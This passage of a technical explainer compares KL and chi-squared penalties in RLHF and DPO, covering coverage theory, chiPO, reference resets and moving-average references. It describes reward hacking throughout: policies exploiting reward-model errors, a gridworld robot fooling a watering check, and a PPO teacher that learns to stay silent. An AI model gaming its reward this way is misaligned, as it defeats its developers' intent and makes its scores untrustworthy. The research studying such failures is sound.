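| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 | 0.60 | 100 |

### Why reward-model training points to chi-squared

A reward model trained on the SFT model's responses has a small average squared error on those responses, if training goes well. Write e for the error r − r*. The policy's average error differs from the SFT model's by

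$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}}[e] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}} - 1\right)\big(e - \bar e\big)\right] \le \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}})\;\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}}(e)}$$

where ē is the average error under the SFT model. The last step is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which says that the average of a product is at most the product of the root mean squares. The bound needs only the variance of the errors, which is roughly what training reduces. The corresponding bound for KL divergence needs the average of exp(λ · error), which can be infinite when errors are heavy-tailed.

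In the earlier example with three possible responses, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 under the SFT model. For the best KL-penalised policy at β = 1, the average error is 0.13. The chi-squared bound is also 0.13, while the KL bound is 0.26.

The argument has two weak points. First, training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which is barely affected by errors in the score difference between responses of very different quality. A score difference of 5 predicts a 99.3% preference and a difference of 7 predicts 99.9%, so mistaking one for the other barely increases the loss. Second, the sample used to measure the variance can miss a rare exploit, which is also a problem for the KL bound.

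### What the best policy looks like

If training subtracts β times the chi-squared divergence from the reward, the best policy multiplies each response's SFT probability by

$$1 + \frac{r(x,y) - \bar r}{2\beta}$$

where r̄ is the SFT model's average score. (When this would be negative for some responses, the policy drops them and the formula changes slightly.) Under the KL penalty the multiplier is proportional to exp(r/β), so halving β squares it. Here halving β only doubles the part that depends on the score. The table gives the best policies for the three-response example.

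| β for chi-squared | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.5% | 14.5% | 0.03% | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 44.8% | 54.9% | 0.3% | 0.54 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 97.9% | 2.1% | 0.87 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 79.9% | 20.1% | −0.20 |

The best true reward with the KL penalty was 0.17, and halving β from 1 was enough for the exploit to take over. With the chi-squared penalty, a developer can cut β to a fiftieth of its best value before the exploit reaches 20%.

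The example favours chi-squared because the only error is on a very rare response and the good response is fairly common. If the SFT model wrote the good response only once in 10,000 times, its probability would rise to just 0.06% under the penalty at β = 0.1. Chi-squared also does little to stop bad habits that are already common. At β = 0.05, the setting that worked best above, agreement in the earlier sycophancy example rises from 50% to 75%, about as much as under the KL penalty. Moya and colleagues argue that a penalty that depends only on the policy and the reference model can't distinguish an exploit from an improvement, and this applies to chi-squared too.

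### Coverage and pessimism

Learning a policy from a fixed set of comparisons is a form of *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the learner can't collect more data. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe its main difficulties as limited coverage and a mismatch between the data and the policy to be learned. Theorists measure coverage with a *coverage coefficient*. The version that matters here is

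$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y|x)}\right] = 1 + \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}})$$

If a policy always writes the same response, its coefficient is 2 when the SFT model writes that response half the time, and 10,000 when the SFT model writes it once in 10,000 times.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses this coefficient to distinguish two kinds of guarantee. Under a *single-policy* guarantee, the amount of data needed to do as well as some good policy depends on how well the data cover that policy. Under an *all-policy* guarantee, it depends on how well the data cover the worst-covered policy that training could produce. An all-policy guarantee is nearly useless for language models because they can produce a vast number of texts that no one has compared.

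Algorithms usually get a single-policy guarantee through *pessimism*, which means marking responses down when there is little data about them. Huang and colleagues argue that KL doesn't mark them down enough. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the KL-penalised policy can make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the supervised fine-tuned model. Their penalty, which mixes chi-squared with KL, limits the increase to roughly 1 + 1/β, or 11 times, up to a constant factor.

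They illustrate the problem with four possible responses and n comparisons. The SFT model writes a safe response, with a true reward of 0.5, half the time. It writes each of two unusual responses with probability 1/(2n), and one of these has a true reward of 1 and the other 0. The rest of the time it writes a worthless fourth response. With 1,000 comparisons, there is a 14% chance that neither unusual response appears in the data, and the reward model may then give the wrong one a reward of 1.

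No algorithm could find the best response from such data, but a good one should at least do about as well as the safe response. Under the KL penalty with β at 0.07, the policy produces the bad response half the time. The best β, about 0.145, gives a true reward of 0.47, which is 0.03 below that of the safe response. With the best chi-squared penalty, the shortfall is 0.001. Huang and colleagues also construct a harder problem in which the KL penalty gives unacceptable results for every β.

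*Best-of-n* sampling can also over-optimise a reward model, even without any training. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that this method can be suboptimal in general, and proposes choosing among the candidates more pessimistically.

### One changed line in direct preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues put the idea into practice by modifying DPO, which infers each response's reward from the policy itself. If z is the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the SFT model, the inferred reward is β log z plus a constant for each prompt, and the loss is

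$$\text{loss}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log z_w - \beta \log z_l\big)$$

where z_w belongs to the preferred response and z_l to the rejected one. The new method, χPO, replaces log z with z + log z:

$$\text{loss}_{\chi\mathrm{PO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_w + \log z_w) - \beta\,(z_l + \log z_l)\big)$$

It also clips the difference inside σ to keep it within a plausible range of rewards.

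Suppose β is 0.05, the preferred response should score 1 point higher than the rejected one, and the rejected response keeps its original probability. To express that difference, DPO has to make the preferred response e²⁰, or 485 million, times as likely as before, while χPO has to make it only 18 times as likely.

The extra z comes from a chi-squared penalty, and the log z comes from the usual KL penalty, which the method keeps. A pure chi-squared penalty can reduce a response's probability to exactly zero, as it did to the ordinary response in the table above, and then the reward can no longer be recovered from the policy. The KL term keeps every probability above zero, and its weight can be very small without weakening the guarantee.

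For χPO, Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall in true reward, compared with any other policy π, is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi}}{n}}$$

if β suits that policy. Matching a policy with a coefficient of 200 therefore takes 100 times as much data as matching one with a coefficient of 2. The constant in front is discouraging, because it grows as exp(2R), where R is the range of the true reward. For a range of 5 points, that is a factor of 22,000. It comes from the insensitivity of the Bradley-Terry loss to large differences, and the bound is more useful for comparing methods than for deciding how many labels to buy.

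They then trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4o judge the summaries against a baseline. The table shows average win rates over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

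χPO tolerates bad settings far better. At its standard setting, though, DPO does almost as well, and the gap of 0.7 points is within the noise. The same β also restrains χPO more, and its policies did stay closer to the SFT model in KL divergence. DPO peaked after about half a pass, so stopping it there might have closed the gap. The experiment is good evidence that χPO is easier to tune, and weak evidence that its best policy is better. χPO didn't eliminate over-optimisation either, since four passes at β = 0.05 cost it more than 8 points.

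### From single responses to long sequences of actions

Laidlaw and colleagues arrived at chi-squared from their definition of a good proxy, which has a correlation of ρ with the true reward over the base policy's behaviour. Let Δr and Δr* be the policy's gains in proxy and true reward over the base policy. Their lower bound is

$$\frac{\Delta r^*}{\sigma_{r^*}} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta r}{\sigma_r} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

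The proof splits the proxy into a part that rises and falls with the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The remainder accounts for 1 − ρ² of the proxy's variance, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits how much the policy can gain from it. For the KL-penalised policy at β = 1 in the three-response example, the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.065, and the actual gain is 0.067.

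The bound suggests subtracting λ times the square root of the chi-squared divergence, with λ = σ_r√(1−ρ²). This makes λ 0.44 standard deviations when the proxy's correlation is 0.9, and 0.92 when it is 0.4.

Laidlaw and colleagues also change what the divergence compares. RLHF compares *action distributions*, the probabilities of each action in a given situation, while they compare *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy ends up in each situation and what it does there, with later steps counting for less. Small changes in action can add up to large changes in situation. In a diabetes care simulator where the proxy counts the cost of treatment, a policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step. Its actions stayed close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost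 no penalty on action distributions can guarantee the true reward.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. The gridworld is a small simulated garden where a robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato appear watered.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Gridworld |
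|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |

Outside RLHF, switching to occupancy measures mattered more than switching to chi-squared, except in the gridworld, where the best result came from making both changes. Penalties on actions brought little or no improvement over the base policy in the pandemic and glucose simulators.

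The occupancy distinction makes no difference for single-turn text. The policy doesn't affect which prompts it receives, and the interaction ends with its response, so the two kinds of divergence are equal. They can differ in a long conversation or when a model uses tools, because an early response changes the model's later inputs.

That leaves only the choice of divergence to explain the RLHF results. The true reward rose by 0.57 over the SFT model with chi-squared and by 0.44 with KL. The difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27), though the chi-squared runs were more consistent (0.07). The true reward came from a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that, with enough training, the policy could exploit that model as well.

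### A second look at the same environments

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) retested the method in the same five environments. Unlike a language model's probabilities, occupancy measures in a simulator can't be computed directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues had estimated the ratios with a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the base policy's. Liu and colleagues found that the discriminator had received too little training, so the policy still visited situations the base policy never reached. Training the discriminator for longer greatly reduced those visits. However, under the error bound that Liu and colleagues prove, halving the error in the ratios takes about 16 times as many samples.

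They also propose training for the worst case. Among all true rewards with a correlation of ρ with the proxy, an imagined adversary picks the one that is worst for the current policy. The policy then maximises

$$\rho\, a - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - a^2}, \qquad a = \frac{\Delta r}{\sigma_r}$$

Subtracting a² limits the penalty to the divergence that was not needed to raise the proxy reward. Policies trained this way had better worst-case rewards and competitive true rewards.

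Both methods need a value for ρ, which developers can't measure without the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues chose their coefficients by looking at the true reward. Liu and colleagues instead chose ρ by the worst-case reward, using 0.4 for RLHF. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it.

### Other divergences

KL and chi-squared belong to a family called *f-divergences*:

$$D_f(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}}\left[f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y|x)}\right)\right]$$

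where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(z) = z log z gives the usual KL divergence, and f(z) = (z − 1)² gives chi-squared. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) analyses the family as a whole, including the forward KL divergence (from the SFT model to the policy) and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both models with their average.

The derivative f′ measures how strongly a penalty resists further increases in a response's probability. The table shows how much f′ has risen when a response is 1,000 times as likely as under the SFT model, and the most it can rise.

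| Divergence | Rise at 1,000 times | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 1,998 | None |
| KL | 6.9 | None |
| α-divergence, α = 0.1 | 5.0 | 10 |
| Forward KL | 1.0 | 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.35 | 0.35 |

When the resistance has a maximum, a large enough overrating can outweigh it however common the response already is. Only the need to leave some probability for other responses then holds the response back. This is why a forward KL penalty let the exploit reach 80% in the three-response example.

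*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) compared DPO variants based on several of these divergences on dialogue and summarisation. Of the four α-divergences it tested, the one closest to ordinary KL (α = 0.1) had the best win rate.

### The price of a stronger penalty

Chi-squared divergence is always at least exp(KL) − 1, so it grows very quickly as a policy moves away from the SFT model. At 8 nats, a KL target that Ziegler and colleagues used, it is at least 2,980. If the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of s, the chi-squared bound at that distance allows an average error of 55s or more, while the KL bound allows only 4s if the errors are normally distributed. To guarantee an average error below 2s with the chi-squared bound, a developer would have to keep the divergence below 4, which requires staying within 1.6 nats of the SFT model.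 The chi-squared bound makes a much weaker assumption about the errors, but it is too loose to be useful at the distances many RLHF policies reach.

Chi-squared is also harder to estimate, because a few responses with enormous ratios dominate the average. Suppose the log ratios are normally distributed, as they roughly would be if many tokens each contributed a little. When the KL divergence is 1 nat, estimating it to within 10% takes about 200 responses, and estimating the chi-squared average to the same precision takes about 640. At 8 nats, the KL estimate needs 25 responses and the chi-squared estimate needs nearly 900 million. A strong chi-squared penalty should keep the policy from moving that far, but a developer can't easily use chi-squared to monitor a policy that already has.

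Sometimes any penalty strong enough to stop the exploit also stops the improvement. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested in four gridworlds whether any penalty weight would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe reference policy and a policy that exploited the proxy. With one way of turning the trained networks into policies, a suitable weight existed in every run of one gridworld and in no run of the other three, for both KL and the square root of chi-squared. With another, chi-squared succeeded in 60%, 40%, 30% and 0% of runs across the four gridworlds, and KL in 40%, 50%, 0% and 0%.

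Chi-squared was therefore slightly better at best, and often did not help. The test is harsh because it considers only three policies, and a penalised run might end at a useful compromise between them. Opryshko and colleagues were also arguing for their own method, which needs no safe reference policy.

### When KL is enough in theory

KL does much better if the scores are pessimistic. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, lower each score by a margin that is larger where data are scarce, before applying the ordinary KL penalty. They prove that halving the policy's shortfall then takes about twice as much data, instead of the usual four times, and that the data need to cover only the best policy. With a chi-squared penalty, they get the same rate without pessimistic scores or any condition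 on coverage.

These results don't contradict Huang and colleagues, because Zhao and colleagues measure the shortfall in penalised reward, while Huang and colleagues measure it in true reward alone. The policy Zhao and colleagues aim for is therefore itself close to the reference model. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) proves a similarly fast rate for forward KL, again with pessimistic scores. Forward KL resists exploits only weakly, so learning a penalised objective quickly is not the same as being protected from a faulty reward model. This work does show that caution can come from the reward model instead of the distance penalty.

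### Later tests on larger models

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) compared χPO with their own method, which trains several policies on separate parts of the data and favours responses that are likely under all of them. With each method stopped at its best point, χPO beat the initial model in 82.8% of comparisons at 7 billion parameters and 70.7% at 8 billion, while their method did so in 87.2% and 76.1%.

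χPO's guarantee assumes that the reference model wrote the responses that people compared, and the common practice of using other models' responses can undermine that guarantee. Here the responses came from a pool of other models, including GPT-4, so a response could be common in the data but rare under the reference model. The chi-squared penalty then discourages responses whose scores are reliable. Barla and colleagues also point out that a developer must know the coverage coefficient in advance to get χPO's best rate. Otherwise, matching a policy with a coefficient of 100 could take 100 times as much data.

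Other researchers have built on the mixture of chi-squared and KL. *SquareχPO* (2025) adapts it to private or corrupted preference labels, and *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) adapts it to data with numerical ratings. But the larger tests compare variants of DPO, so they don't show whether chi-squared would improve PPO with a well-tuned KL penalty. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still presents a KL penalty, often measured from the SFT model, as the typical choice for RLHF.

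## What if the SFT model is a poor reference, or the reference moves?

Whichever divergence developers use, they still have to choose the model to measure it from. The usual choice, the SFT model, can be much worse than the policy they want. In summarisation experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, who proposed gradient regularisation, the SFT models beat the reference summaries in only 16% to 28% of comparisons. A penalty for moving away from such a model discourages improvements as well as exploitation of the reward model.

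Suppose an SFT model answers one question correctly half the time and another, on a subject its training examples hardly covered, 1% of the time. The reward model rightly gives correct answers one point more than wrong ones. With β at 0.3, the best penalised policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 28 for both questions. Accuracy rises to 97% on the first but only 22% on the second. So the penalty limits improvement most where the SFT model is weakest.

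An SFT model can also give some probability to responses that the people who wrote its examples would never write. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the divergence from those people to the model. This divergence is an average over what people write, so it penalises the model heavily for missing something they write but only slightly for leaving some probability on something they don't. RLHF then limits a different divergence, from the policy to the SFT model, so the policy can stay close to the SFT model and still be far from the people. Suppose the SFT model matches people except that it writes a certain insult 1% of the time, and they never write it. The divergence from people to model is only 0.01 nats. If the policy differs from the SFT model only by writing the insult 10% of the time, its divergence from the SFT model is only 0.14 nats, but its divergence from the people is infinite.

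### An imitator in a new situation

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this problem is worst in situations without precedent. They analyse an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced people's past behaviour. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length, and gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts what people did. The proof of their main theorem goes roughly like this:

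1. Take any program that predicts people well. Alter it so that it behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then pursues a very high reward.
2. The event has never happened, so past behaviour fits both programs equally well.
3. The altered program is longer only by the code that recognises the event, computes the reward and searches for a way to get it. If that code takes b bits, the altered program keeps at least 2⁻ᵇ of the original's weight.
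4. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking behaviour a share of about 2⁻ᵇ or more. A policy that adopts this behaviour has a KL divergence of at most about 0.69 nats per bit, however long it continues.

The limit does not depend on how safe the imitated people were or on how much of their behaviour the imitator has seen. More data only makes simple unprecedented events harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They compare this to developing self-driving cars, where developers keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

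The theorem matters if near-maximal reward is dangerous, which Cohen and colleagues assume on the basis of earlier work. It proves only that such a policy exists, and training might not find it. How much the theorem matters in practice also depends on the length of the code. If the extra code took 1,000 bits, the limit would be about 690 nats, far above the KL targets that RLHF projects use. No computer can run the ideal imitator, so a real SFT model may give simple but inhuman behaviour much less probability, or much more.

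### A teacher who stops talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in practice by training a policy with PPO to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an openly available pretrained model, played the student and also served as the reference. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply was, and the policy's reward was the sum of these scores. A constant KL coefficient was hard to tune, because either the policy found a high-scoring strategy and the penalty no longer restrained it, or it never found one. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget over the whole 256-token conversation.

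With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5 each. Empty messages use few tokens, so more of them fit into a conversation. The teacher used most of its budget in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so staying silent added little divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher fell silent less reliably. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat teacher's in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat teacher's in 89%.

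A divergence of 10 nats is enough to turn a behaviour that occurs in one conversation in 22,000 into one that occurs in every conversation. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly answer a student with silence. They infer that the policy was more than 10 nats from real people, although it was within 10 nats of the model that imitates them.

In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was about as common as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more common at 20. The researchers therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token, since a low average can hide a single early switch to bad behaviour.

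The experiment is small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because it had learned too little. Summing the reward over replies also creates an obvious incentive to have many short ones. The reference was a pretrained model, and fine-tuning it on good teaching might have made silence much less likely. The finding most likely to generalise is that a repetitive habit may need many nats to start but very few to continue.

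Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as the reference. It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of people's behaviour gives it. If one plausible model gives two actions 60% and 40%, and another gives them 30% and 70%, the imitator gives them 30% and 40%. It asks a person for help the remaining 30% of the time. As long as one of the plausible models is correct, a KL limit measured from this imitator is at least as strict as one measured from the people themselves. But the researchers know of no practical way to build it for a language model, and its caution might also rule out useful behaviour that no person would think of.

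### Resetting the reference

Other researchers update the reference during training instead. A *reference reset* copies the current policy into the reference model, which returns the measured divergence to zero. Training then continues with the same β.

In theory, this only weakens the penalty. If the first round of training reaches its optimum, the policy π₁ is the SFT model reweighted by exp(r/β). The second round uses π₁ as its reference, so its optimum multiplies π₁ by the same factor again:

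$$\pi_2(y|x) \propto \pi_1(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \propto \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y|x)\, e^{2r(x,y)/\beta}$$

After k rounds, with k − 1 resets between them, the optimum is

$$\pi_k(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/(\beta/k)}$$

This is also the best policy for a single round with the original SFT model as the reference and a coefficient of β/k. Five rounds at β = 0.3 should therefore produce the same policy as one long round at β = 0.06. In the Bayesian reading of the penalty, resets count the same evidence k times, so they should lead to more over-optimisation.

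Ackermann and colleagues found the opposite in most of their summarisation runs. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the preference labels and judged the final policies against the reference summaries. They used the same variant of GRPO as in their AlpacaFarm runs and reset the reference model every 200 steps. They tuned β for both the fixed and the reset versions.

| Win rate against reference summaries | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
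|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets added about 16 points for two of the models and 8 for a third, but nothing for the larger Qwen model. With resets, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the 2.8-billion-parameter one trained with a fixed reference.

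A weaker penalty does not explain the gain. For the smaller Pythia model, no fixed β the researchers tried gave gold scores as high as the resets did. Keeping the original reference and lowering the coefficient to β/i in round i, which has the same ideal optimum as resets in every round, helped, but less than resets did. In another comparison, a reset run and a fixed-reference run had similar proxy rewards at about the point where the formula predicts a match, but the reset run had a clearly higher gold reward.

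### Why resets might help

The formula describes where training would end, but Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to the path training takes. At the start of each round, the proxy reward rises quickly and its gradient is large. After the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks and the policy settles on a flatter peak, much as it does with gradient regularisation. In the smaller Pythia model, they found that the reward model's loss on the policy's own summaries fell as the gradient shrank. The next round therefore started where the scores were more accurate, and the new reference kept the policy near that region. With a lower β and the original reference, the penalty still pulls the policy back towards the SFT model, which may be why lowering β helped less.

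If this explanation is right, longer rounds should work better, because the gradient shrinks only after the reward has stalled. They generally did, although rounds of 400 steps took too much computation to be practical. But the tracked measurements come from a single model, and a correlation between gradient, flatness and accuracy doesn't prove that flatness made the scores accurate.

The gain also failed to carry over to AlpacaFarm. Compared with a fixed KL penalty, resets raised the win rate there by 0.5 points for the smallest Qwen model, but lowered it by 0.5 points for the middle size and 3.6 points for the largest. In three repeats with the middle size, resets beat the fixed penalty only in the one with the most accurate reward model. The summarisation reward models were trained on about 278,000 comparisons, and those for AlpacaFarm on 86,000 at most. Perhaps resets help only when the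 reward model remains accurate some way from the SFT model. The AlpacaFarm runs were also short, which left less time for resets to help.

The summarisation results weaken the claim that staying close to the original SFT model protects a policy. The argument from training data gives a reason to trust scores near that model, but doesn't imply that scores are wrong everywhere else. The reset runs seem to have found another region where the scores were fairly accurate. These runs were still strongly restrained within each round. For the smaller Pythia model, the researchers searched for β between 0.2 and 0.4 with resets, but between 0.03 and 0.08 without them. The policy may have been protected because it moved slowly enough to settle before moving again.

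### Moving references in DPO

DPO also has a reference model. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) update it in two ways and call the result *trust-region DPO*. A *hard update* copies the policy into the reference after a set number of steps, like a reset. A *soft update* moves the reference's parameters part of the way towards the policy's at every step.

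Gorbatovski and colleagues update the reference to counter a problem with DPO, which often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response and so makes other text, which no one has compared, more likely. As the margin between the two responses grows, the loss flattens and the pair has less influence on training. Its weight in the gradient falls from 50% at a margin of zero to only 5% at a margin of 3. Updating the reference shrinks the margins again, which they think helps training to escape the decline in both probabilities.

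They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue with several values of β and having GPT-4 rate qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. At small divergences from the SFT model, fixed and moving references gave similar ratings. At larger ones, ratings fell with the fixed reference, while ratings with the moving reference peaked higher and farther from the SFT model. Lowering β alone did not produce this higher peak. With Llama 3 8B, hard updates raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, from 18.2% to 27.7%.

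Other results are less favourable. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, soft updates lost more comparisons with ordinary DPO than they won, on both dialogue and summarisation. Ackermann and colleagues compared DPO with and without a moving reference on summarisation, and the differences ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 1.8. They suggest that DPO benefits less because it has no separate reward model with sharp peaks for a policy to climb. But DPO's gains on AlpacaEval were large, so that can't be the whole explanation, unless GPT-4 scored the new responses higher for something that the gold reward model did not reward.

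### References that trail behind

The reference can also be a moving average of past policies. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, worry that the SFT model holds the policy back too much. They start with the SFT model as the reference and, after every training step, replace each of its parameters with 99% of the old value plus 1% of the policy's. The reference therefore follows the policy and holds it back less than a fixed SFT model would. They later merge several policies trained this way and move the merged parameters part of the way back towards the starting model, which restores some of the original restraint. They compare policies by plotting reward against KL divergence, but the reward is the reward model's own score, so a better curve doesn't show that a policy over-optimises less.

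The equations in *EMA Policy Gradient*, which also uses a moving average, show how this differs from a fixed reference. Suppose that the reward keeps pushing the parameters in one direction with constant force. With a fixed reference, the penalty grows until it balances the push and the policy stops. With a moving average, the reference follows at a constant distance, and the policy keeps moving at a fraction of its unpenalised speed:

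$$\frac{1-\eta}{1-\eta+c}$$

Here η is the share of its old value that the reference keeps at each step, and c is the product of the learning rate, β and the sensitivity of the model's outputs to that change in the parameters. With η at 0.99 and c at 0.04, the policy moves at 20% of its unpenalised speed. A moving-average reference therefore slows the policy without limiting how far it can eventually move.

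A moving-average reference raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 31.2% to 34.8% on seven sets of questions, which the model answered using a search engine. WARP's version, which includes the penalty for the whole response in the reward, reached 10.6%. The paper attributes this low accuracy to the length of the responses, since each token then incurs a penalty for the divergence of every later token.

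Resets serve a similar purpose in long runs that train models to reason. In the Nvidia report *Scaling Up RL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science and puzzles in eight successive runs. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the KL term came to dominate the loss and the updates shrank, even with β at only 0.0001. They reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving. At one point the coding score collapsed, and training recovered after a reset. But they also restarted the optimiser at each reset and sometimes changed the data or other settings, so we can't credit the recovery to the new reference alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a simpler schedule for a 32-billion-parameter model, with a new reference every 400 steps and β at 0.001.

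### Drifting one round at a time

The rewards in these reasoning runs and in the search experiments came mostly from checking answers, which still works however far the policy moves. A learned reward model's accuracy depends on its data, and resetting the reference adds no new data. Training has also already pushed the new reference towards high scores, including those the reward model gave by mistake.

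The earlier example with three possible responses shows how this can go wrong. The table gives the best policy after each round at β = 2, with a reset after every round.

| Round | Exploit | True reward | KL from current reference (nats) | KL from SFT model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1.3% | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 11.8% | −0.30 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 57.3% | −2.68 | 0.61 | 4.77 |
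| 5 | 92.7% | −4.59 | 0.32 | 8.33 |

The policy never ends a round more than 0.61 nats from its current reference. This divergence even falls in the fifth round, when the exploit takes over almost completely. A developer who monitored only the divergence used in the penalty would see no sign of a problem. Keeping a frozen copy of the SFT model and measuring the divergence from that as well would reveal the drift, but not whether it was harmful. People would have to judge some of the policy's responses before each reset to find that out, and their judgements could also help retrain the reward model.

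The timing of resets also matters. The Nvidia researchers reset the reference when progress stalled, which makes sense if a program can check whether later answers are correct. With a learned reward model, the proxy reward may stop rising because the penalty is holding the policy at the edge of the region where the scores are reliable, and a reset would then let the policy move beyond that region.

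## When is the penalty left out, and what is used instead?

If the KL penalty guards against errors that a reward model makes away from its training data, it should matter less when a rule checks the answer. A program that compares a final answer with an answer key is about as accurate on unusual responses as on ordinary ones. Developers who train on such checks, a method known as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), should therefore be able to drop the penalty, while those who train on reward models or judge models should have more reason to keep it.

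### What developers do

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, the algorithm behind many reasoning models, with a penalty in its loss for KL divergence from a reference model. The paper also described GRPO's comparisons within a group of responses as a good match for reward models, which learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. In December 2025, *DeepSeek-V3.2*, from the same developer, reported that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none at all can work better.

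*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, removes the penalty from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". This stage covers mathematics, science, code and problems that the model solves with tools. An automatic evaluation or a judge model chosen for the domain marks each response right or wrong. In a later stage, for general conversation, the developers combine rules with two kinds of learned reward. They warn that one of these, a conventional reward model that outputs a score, is easier to exploit. They also include expert-written responses, because optimising on model-written text alone tends to produce verbose and formulaic writing.

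GLM-5's developers left out the KL penalty while the policy learned to reason, then used KL divergence in a final stage meant to recover skills that earlier stages had eroded. In that stage, each token in the policy's response is rewarded with the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under an earlier checkpoint to its probability under the policy. Averaged over the policy's own responses, this reward is the negative of the KL divergence from the checkpoint, so maximising it pulls the policy back towards earlier versions of itself.

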